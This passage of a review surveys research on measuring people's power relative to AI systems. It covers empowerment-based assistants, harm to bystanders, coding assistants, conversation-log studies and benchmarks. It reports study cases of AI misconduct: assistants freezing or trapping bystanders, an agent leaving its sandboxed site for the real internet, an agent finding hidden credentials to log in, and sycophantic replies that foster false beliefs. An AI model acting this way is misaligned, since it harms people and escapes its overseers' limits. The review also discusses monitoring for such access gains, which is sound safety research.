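One source of such errors is the way a system obtains its world model. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning*, a study that Heitzig co-authored, Djaffal, Jamal and colleagues (2026) had five language models turn written descriptions into formal models of the kind needed to calculate power. For nine simple games with known rules, 134 of 135 attempts produced a model that ran correctly, but only 28 matched the reference exactly. Most errors on the games added something, such as extra states, whereas in open-ended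 situations most of the language models left things out. Some of the mismatches may be reasonable choices about how much detail to include, but goal-attainment power is sensitive to them. For the same description of a seating dispute at a dinner in Riyadh, one language model produced five final outcomes and another produced two. Djaffal and colleagues did not calculate power, but if each final outcome were a goal, a person's power could be at most 2.32 bits with five outcomes and 1 bit with two.

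Ruiz-Serra and colleagues offer a partial check that uses records of what people actually did. It needs two figures: the share P of interactions in which people attain the goal they were pursuing, and the share Q of all listed goals that an average interaction satisfies. Goal revelation is then at least

P × log₂(P/Q) + (1 − P) × log₂((1 − P)/(1 − Q)).

With three kinds of outcome as goals, Q is 1/3. If people pursue each equally often, P is 1 in A, which gives 1.585 bits, and 1/2 in C, which gives 0.085. The result must be read together with P, because if an AI system made sure that claimants never got what they wanted, P would be 0 and the formula would give 0.585 bits, more than in C. Using the formula also requires knowing which goal each person was pursuing, which Heitzig and Potham wanted to avoid.

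Better world models and better records would not settle which goals belong on the list. If a system entered every goal twice under slightly different descriptions, everyone's measured power would rise by one bit. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues do not consider any of the measures they study a safe objective by itself, and they mention a companion manuscript on how a system could exploit the choice of goals.

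## What has been measured: assistants, bystanders and users

Most experiments that measure a person's power take place in small simulated worlds, because a researcher can list every option there and knows what each action will do. The "person" is usually a program too. Studies of real people have had to use less direct measures, such as which suggestions people accept or how often they leave moral judgements to an assistant.

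### Helping someone whose goal is unknown

An assistant can try to guess what a person wants and help her get it. *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) compares this approach with an assistant that ignores the person's goal and tries to increase her empowerment. In one test, four heavy blocks surrounded a simulated person in the middle of a grid, and only the assistant could move them. When the goal-guessing assistant chose between two possible goals, one of them correct, the person always reached her goal, in 2.6 steps on average. She reached it in 55% of trials when the correct goal was missing from the assistant's list, and in 50% when the assistant treated every square as a possible goal. In the failures, the assistant had moved a block onto the goal, and the person then waited beside it, which gave the assistant no further evidence of what she wanted. With the assistant that maximised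 her empowerment, she always reached the goal, but took 4.8 steps on average.

Du and colleagues calculated empowerment as the logarithm of the number of different end states in 1,000 sampled runs, so their measure counts options. Options that lead to the same place count only once. In their example, a robot controls four doors, but one is too small for the person and two others lead to the same place, so opening all four gives her no more empowerment than opening two. But in the grid, an end state includes the positions of the blocks as well as the person's, and some differences between end states may not matter to her.

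This calculation was too slow for a test in which real people used thrusters to land a simulated spacecraft. Du and colleagues instead used the variance of the states in which the craft could end up, a rough measure of diversity. The assistant learned to steady the craft, and players landed more often. But when the variance had too much weight in the assistant's objective, the assistant overrode the player.

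Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021), in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, wanted a helper that could learn just by watching another agent move. They used three estimates of the other agent's choice:

- Discrete choice is the number of states it can reach within n steps.
- Entropic choice is the entropy of the state it will be in after n steps, given how it usually behaves.
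- Immediate choice is the entropy of its next action.

In one scenario, a door stayed open only while the helper stood on a switch, and the other agent had to go through the door to reach an apple. Across three simulated environments, the helpers did about as well as agents trained explicitly to cooperate, and sometimes better. Franzmeyer and colleagues also describe failures in which giving the other agent more choice did not help it.

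Entropic choice is easier to estimate than empowerment because it does not subtract the uncertainty due to chance. The two are equal if every action has only one possible result and both are calculated with probabilities from the agent's usual behaviour. If actions are unreliable, entropic choice is higher, as Suppes's entropy would be if applied to outcomes. A helper that maximised entropic choice would therefore have a reason to make the office's procedures less reliable.

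*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024), by Vivek Myers and colleagues, estimates empowerment by contrastive learning, which trains a neural network to distinguish the future that followed an action from futures that did not. This makes the approach practical in settings with too many states to count. Myers and colleagues did not test it with real people. They also point out that a designer must decide whom to empower, and that reversing the sign of the objective would produce an assistant that minimises a person's power.

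### What happens to a bystander

Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, a revised version of *When Empowerment Disempowers*, added to such experiments a bystander whom the assistant was not trying to help. Their measure of the bystander's loss is

bystander's empowerment with a random assistant − bystander's empowerment with the trained assistant,

where each term adds up the bystander's empowerment at every step of a run, with later steps discounted. They use effective empowerment, which, like Rommeswinkel's F, is based on how people usually behave and not on the choices that would give them the most influence.

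The experiments used 400 randomly generated five-by-five grids. The user and the bystander each walked towards a goal, and a new goal appeared whenever one of them reached it. Boxes blocked their way. One version of the assistant learned to increase the user's empowerment, and another learned to infer the user's goal and help with it. The table shows the share of grids in which the bystander lost empowerment.

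| What the assistant could do | Assistant increased the user's empowerment | Assistant inferred the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

Assistants harmed bystanders in several ways. Some pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal and then stood on the goal. Others made a narrow gap and stayed in it. Assistants that could freeze the bystander did so when the bystander tried to move near the user. Yang and colleagues suggest that the assistant that inferred goals treated the bystander's movements as interference with the user's. The assistant that maximised empowerment assumed the bystander would move at random, so it had less to gain from freezing anyone.

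A more capable assistant therefore does not always harm bystanders more. When the assistant that maximised empowerment could move any box, it could help the user in more ways, and fewer of them hurt the bystander. But the percentages measure only how often the bystander lost something, and the definition counts any fall, however small.

The choice of baseline also affects the results. In some grids, a box trapped the bystander in a corner from the start, and the trained assistant didn't move it because freeing the bystander did nothing for the user. This counts as a loss because the baseline is an assistant that moves boxes at random, which would sometimes have freed the bystander by accident. Compared with having no assistant, the bystander has lost nothing. The same choice of baseline arises in the claimant's case if an AI system learns to find evidence for some people's appeals and not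 for hers.

The calculation also simplifies the definition by covering only the next three steps and assuming that everyone, including the trained assistant, moves at random during them. It therefore reflects the positions the assistant has created, but not what the assistant is about to do next.

One possible remedy is to have the assistant maximise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. Yang and colleagues tried this on 110 further grids. In 106 of them, an assistant that considered only the user disempowered the bystander. With the joint objective, the bystander's empowerment rose in 52% of these 106 grids and did not change significantly in the rest. But users reached their goals less often. An assistant with many bystanders would also need to know what each of them could do.

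### Leaving decisions to the programmer

Text has far more possible states than a small grid, so a researcher cannot count them. Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, avoid the count in an assistant that suggests how to continue a computer program. They start from an upper bound on the influence of the next piece of text that a programmer writes:

I(next piece; later text) = H(next piece) − H(next piece | later text) ≤ H(next piece).

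If a language model can easily predict the next piece of code, that code has low entropy, so the programmer gains little influence by typing it. Ellis and colleagues cut each finished program at a random point and find the longest continuation whose probability stays above a threshold. They train the assistant to suggest that continuation and stop, so it fills in routine code and the programmer takes over where the code becomes hard to predict.

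They first tested the method on 554 programming problems, with another language model in place of the programmer. With one small assistant model trained this way, the simulated programmer solved 17.6% of the problems. It solved at most 7.0% when the same assistant model was untrained or had been trained on continuations of other lengths.

Eighteen people then worked on programming problems with two assistants. One had the new training, and the other was the original model with a limit on the length of its suggestions. The participants did not know which was which.

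| Result | Trained assistant | Original model |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who would rather use it | 78% | 22% |
| Suggestions per person | about 208 | about 333 |
| Average length of a suggestion, in characters | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Share of suggestions accepted | 8.1% | 6.2% |
| Characters later deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.6 | 12.9 |

Ellis and colleagues conclude that people like an assistant that writes only what is obvious. This is encouraging, but the comparison measured what people preferred and kept, not how much influence they had over the finished program. The problems were also short exercises with a known correct result, which leave a programmer fewer real decisions than most software does.

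The bound limits a writer's influence when her text is predictable, but she may also have little influence when it is unpredictable. For example, a variable's name can be hard to guess and still make no difference to what the program does, like the comments in the claimant's comment box.

The method has a more serious problem if an AI system has influenced what people do. In the simulations, the threshold was 0.32 bits, which corresponds to a probability of about 80%. Suppose an assistant used the same rule in the claimant's case and made any decision for her that it could predict with at least that probability. In A, people in her position settle half the time, so the assistant would leave the decision to her. In D, she settles 90% of the time because of the system's advice, so the assistant would settle on her behalf. The assistant would thus take over decisions that the system had already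 made predictable.

### The power of the agent itself

Measuring whether people are losing power relative to AI systems also requires measuring how much power the systems have. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) estimates this from written records of an agent's actions and its later observations. A neural network is trained to predict the later observations with and without the agent's action as an input, and the difference between the predictions is used to estimate effective empowerment.

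The written records make it hard to decide which states are the same. "The agent is at x = 2, y = 1" and "the agent stands at x, y = 2, 1" describe one position, but a program that compares strings counts two. In a small grid where Song and colleagues could calculate the true values, counting strings gave a typical error of 0.30 bits when the descriptions varied. Their method reduced the error to 0.05 bits by using a network to give similar descriptions similar numerical representations. The network's measure of which sentences mean the same thing replaces a person's judgement of which options are similar.

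Song and colleagues compared four language models on copies of real websites to see whether measuring empowerment could replace testing on specific tasks. On three of the four types of site, agents with more empowerment also did better at the tasks, with rank correlations from 0.83 to 0.94. The shopping site, where agents also had to reason about prices, showed no such relationship, and the correlation across all sites was only 0.39.

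The measure can count a model's behavior as empowerment even when the model is failing at its task. One model left the copy of a discussion site in 40% of its attempts and browsed the real internet, which raised its measured empowerment. In a customer-service test where every model did badly, the weaker ones invented invalid commands, and the method recorded the resulting variety of error messages as influence.

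The measure was more useful for detecting a gain in access. Song and colleagues removed the automatic login from a shop's administration page and hid the username and password on another page. One agent found them and logged in on 137 of 182 attempts. Estimated empowerment averaged 0.27 bits when an agent entered valid login details and −0.09 bits when it entered invalid ones. True mutual information cannot be negative, so the second figure reflects error in the approximation. A monitor could look for such jumps without a list of every kind of access an agent should not have.

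Estimating a person's empowerment in the same way would require records of what she did and what happened to her afterwards. The websites these agents worked on logged everything, but the benefits office logs only what she files. And if the system's own empowerment jumped when it gained control over appeals, that alone would not show that she had lost anything.

### What people leave to an assistant

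Several studies have looked for signs of lost control in the plentiful records of conversations between people and AI assistants. *Who's in Charge?*, by Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, covers 1.5 million conversations with the assistant Claude during one week of December 2025. It looks for conversations that could lead a person to believe something false, to adopt value judgements that are not her own, or to act against her values. A language model rated each conversation for these three risks, from "none" to "severe". More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human rater's.

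Severe cases were rare. A severe risk of false beliefs, the most common type, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, often because the assistant agreed emphatically with what the person already believed. At 100 million conversations a day, that rate would amount to 76,000 a day. The other two types each appeared in between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations. The combined rate of moderate and severe cases was about 8% for conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 5% for health and for society and culture, and below 1% for software.

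These figures describe a risk, because a transcript rarely shows what the person did next. The study found signs that people had actually adopted or acted on false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations, and signs that they had acted against their own values in 0.018%. In some of these cases, people sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had written and then regretted it. The true rates are probably higher, since someone who regrets a message may not return to tell the assistant.

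In a separate sample of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations, moderate and severe cases increased between late 2024 and late 2025. The people giving ratings may have changed over that period, so the study does not attribute the rise to any one cause. Users rated conversations with a moderate or severe risk more favourably than average. Their ratings fell below average when they had already acted against their values and, often, expressed regret. A system that learns from immediate approval would therefore get the wrong signal in most of these cases.

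None of this measures an opportunity set. The study's definition allows a prisoner to be empowered within his situation if he understands it and acts on his own values. By that definition, the claimant is not disempowered in B if she knows that the appeal and the court are no longer available and chooses the settlement she likes best. Making her options unreliable or revocable need not count as disempowerment either. Steering does count, because it leads her to settle when she wants a hearing. Most rankings of options miss steering, but some detect the other three changes.

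*Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026) classifies 244,959 conversations by who is in charge of the task, on a five-level scale from the AI acting alone to complete human control. In 72% of conversations, the person led and the AI assisted, which is the fourth level. The AI did all or nearly all of the work in 18.2% of conversations, most often when it was producing documents.

A person who leads a conversation may still have little control over what comes of it. *When History Overrides Intent* (2026) argues that someone who has the final say over whether to use a text does not necessarily control the action it carries out. For example, the claimant might approve a letter to the office without noticing that it withdraws her appeal, and a log would still record that she made the final decision.

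People seem to care which decisions they keep. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) asked people what they would want an AI to do in everyday tasks. In 76.8% of the answers about scheduling appointments and 70.4% of those about translation, people wanted the AI to do the task by itself. For emotional problems, one person wanted a "sounding board". Many wanted to hand over most of a task but approve any important change. Such answers could help in choosing reference preferences or a list of goals, but they describe what people want after they have begun to use AI.

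### Scoring the assistant instead of the person

A benchmark can avoid the problem of missing information about users by inventing the users. For *HumanAgencyBench*, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) had a language model write 500 user messages for each of six tests and scored the replies of 25 assistants. A second language model started each reply at ten points and deducted points for each fault it found from a list.

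| Behaviour | What a good reply does | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid value manipulation | Respects an unusual value that the user has stated | 42.1% |
| Correct misinformation | Points out a false claim in the user's message | 39.6% |
| Defer important decisions | Does not make a major life decision for the user | 39.2% |
| Encourage learning | Guides a student without giving the answer | 33.5% |
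| Maintain social boundaries | Does not agree to be a partner or a professional adviser | 33.0% |
| Ask clarifying questions | Asks for missing information before answering | 24.2% |

No developer's models did best on every measure. Anthropic's scored highest overall but lowest on avoiding value manipulation, at 25.1%. Scores also did not improve steadily with newer models. Versions of Claude 3.5 scored between 89% and 94% on social boundaries, while the Claude 4 models scored between 12% and 24%.

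The test of value manipulation shows that an assistant's score can depend heavily on whose preferences count. The test's simulated users care a great deal about something odd, such as palindromes, and have to choose between that and an ordinary benefit like money. An assistant loses points if it steers them towards the money. A measure based on reference preferences would probably give the palindromes no weight, because no reasonable person is likely to rank options by them.

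Sturgeon and colleagues also asked 468 people to rate 900 of the replies. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement, the language model's agreement with the average human rating was 0.58, while an individual's agreement with the average of the other raters was 0.32. This supports using the language model as a rater, but also suggests that people disagree a good deal about what it means to support someone's agency.

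The scores measure how an assistant replies to a single message from an imaginary user. They do not show how many options anyone has, or whether real people with a high-scoring assistant control more of their lives. An assistant that refuses to advise the claimant would do well on the test about important decisions, even if she missed the deadline for her appeal. Sturgeon and colleagues say developers should not try to maximise the scores.

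### Which inputs are available

The experiments in simulated worlds mostly use measures that resemble counting options or channel capacity, while the studies of real use depend on someone's judgement about values or good conduct.

| Study | Closest kind of measure | Inputs it needed |
|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | Count in the grid, diversity for the spacecraft | A simulation and the person's possible actions |
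| Franzmeyer and colleagues | Count, or entropy of outcomes | Observations of how the other agent moves |
| *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* | Channel capacity | Records of actions and what followed |
| Yang and colleagues | Channel capacity, with usual behaviour | A world model and a baseline assistant |
| Ellis and colleagues | Upper bound on the same quantity | Finished programs and a language model |
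| Song and colleagues | Channel capacity, with usual behaviour, for the AI agent | Records of actions and observations |
| *Who's in Charge?* | Preference, based on the person's own values | Conversations and a rating scheme |
| *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* | None; it records who leads | Conversations and a five-level scale |
| *When History Overrides Intent* | None; it concerns control over delegated actions | What the user now wants and what the assistant is allowed to do |
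| *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* | Preference | Survey answers |
| Sturgeon and colleagues | Capability, loosely | Invented messages and a list of faults |

Whether a measure can be used outside the laboratory depends on which inputs the setting provides.

| Input | Grid world | Chat log | National institution, such as a benefits office |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of options | Complete | Only the options somebody mentions | Formal remedies are in the rules, but not everyone can use them |
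| World model | Exact | Mostly missing, because the log ends before the person acts | Partial, from records of past cases |
| Preferences or goals | Chosen by the researcher | Sometimes stated, perhaps under the assistant's influence | Surveys and the claims people file |
| Baseline | The same grid with a different assistant | Earlier conversations, often with other people | Earlier records, or regions without the system |
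| Unused powers | Listed in the rules of the simulation | Absent | In laws, contracts and software permissions |

In a grid world, a researcher can calculate any of the measures, including Heitzig and Potham's goal-attainment power, which requires more information than most because it also needs a model of how people behave. A chat log contains almost none of the information these measures require, so researchers who study conversations assess how a person makes choices and learn little about which options she has.

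More data are available for the benefits office. Its rules list the remedies, and its files show how many people appealed, how long they waited and how many won. This is enough to count the remedies, to group them into similarity classes if an outside body defines the classes, and to estimate roughly how reliable each remedy is. But the files leave out everyone who never appealed. Someone would have to ask these people whether they could not understand the form, followed an assistant's advice not to appeal or were content with the decision.

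The office could also create a fairly good baseline by introducing the system in some regions first and comparing them with the others over the same period. This comparison is possible only until the system is in use everywhere. Records from before the system was introduced are a weaker baseline, because laws and the number of claims also change.

Case files record only what happened, so they would not show revocability. To tell A from E, an inspector would have to check the system's permissions and who can change them.
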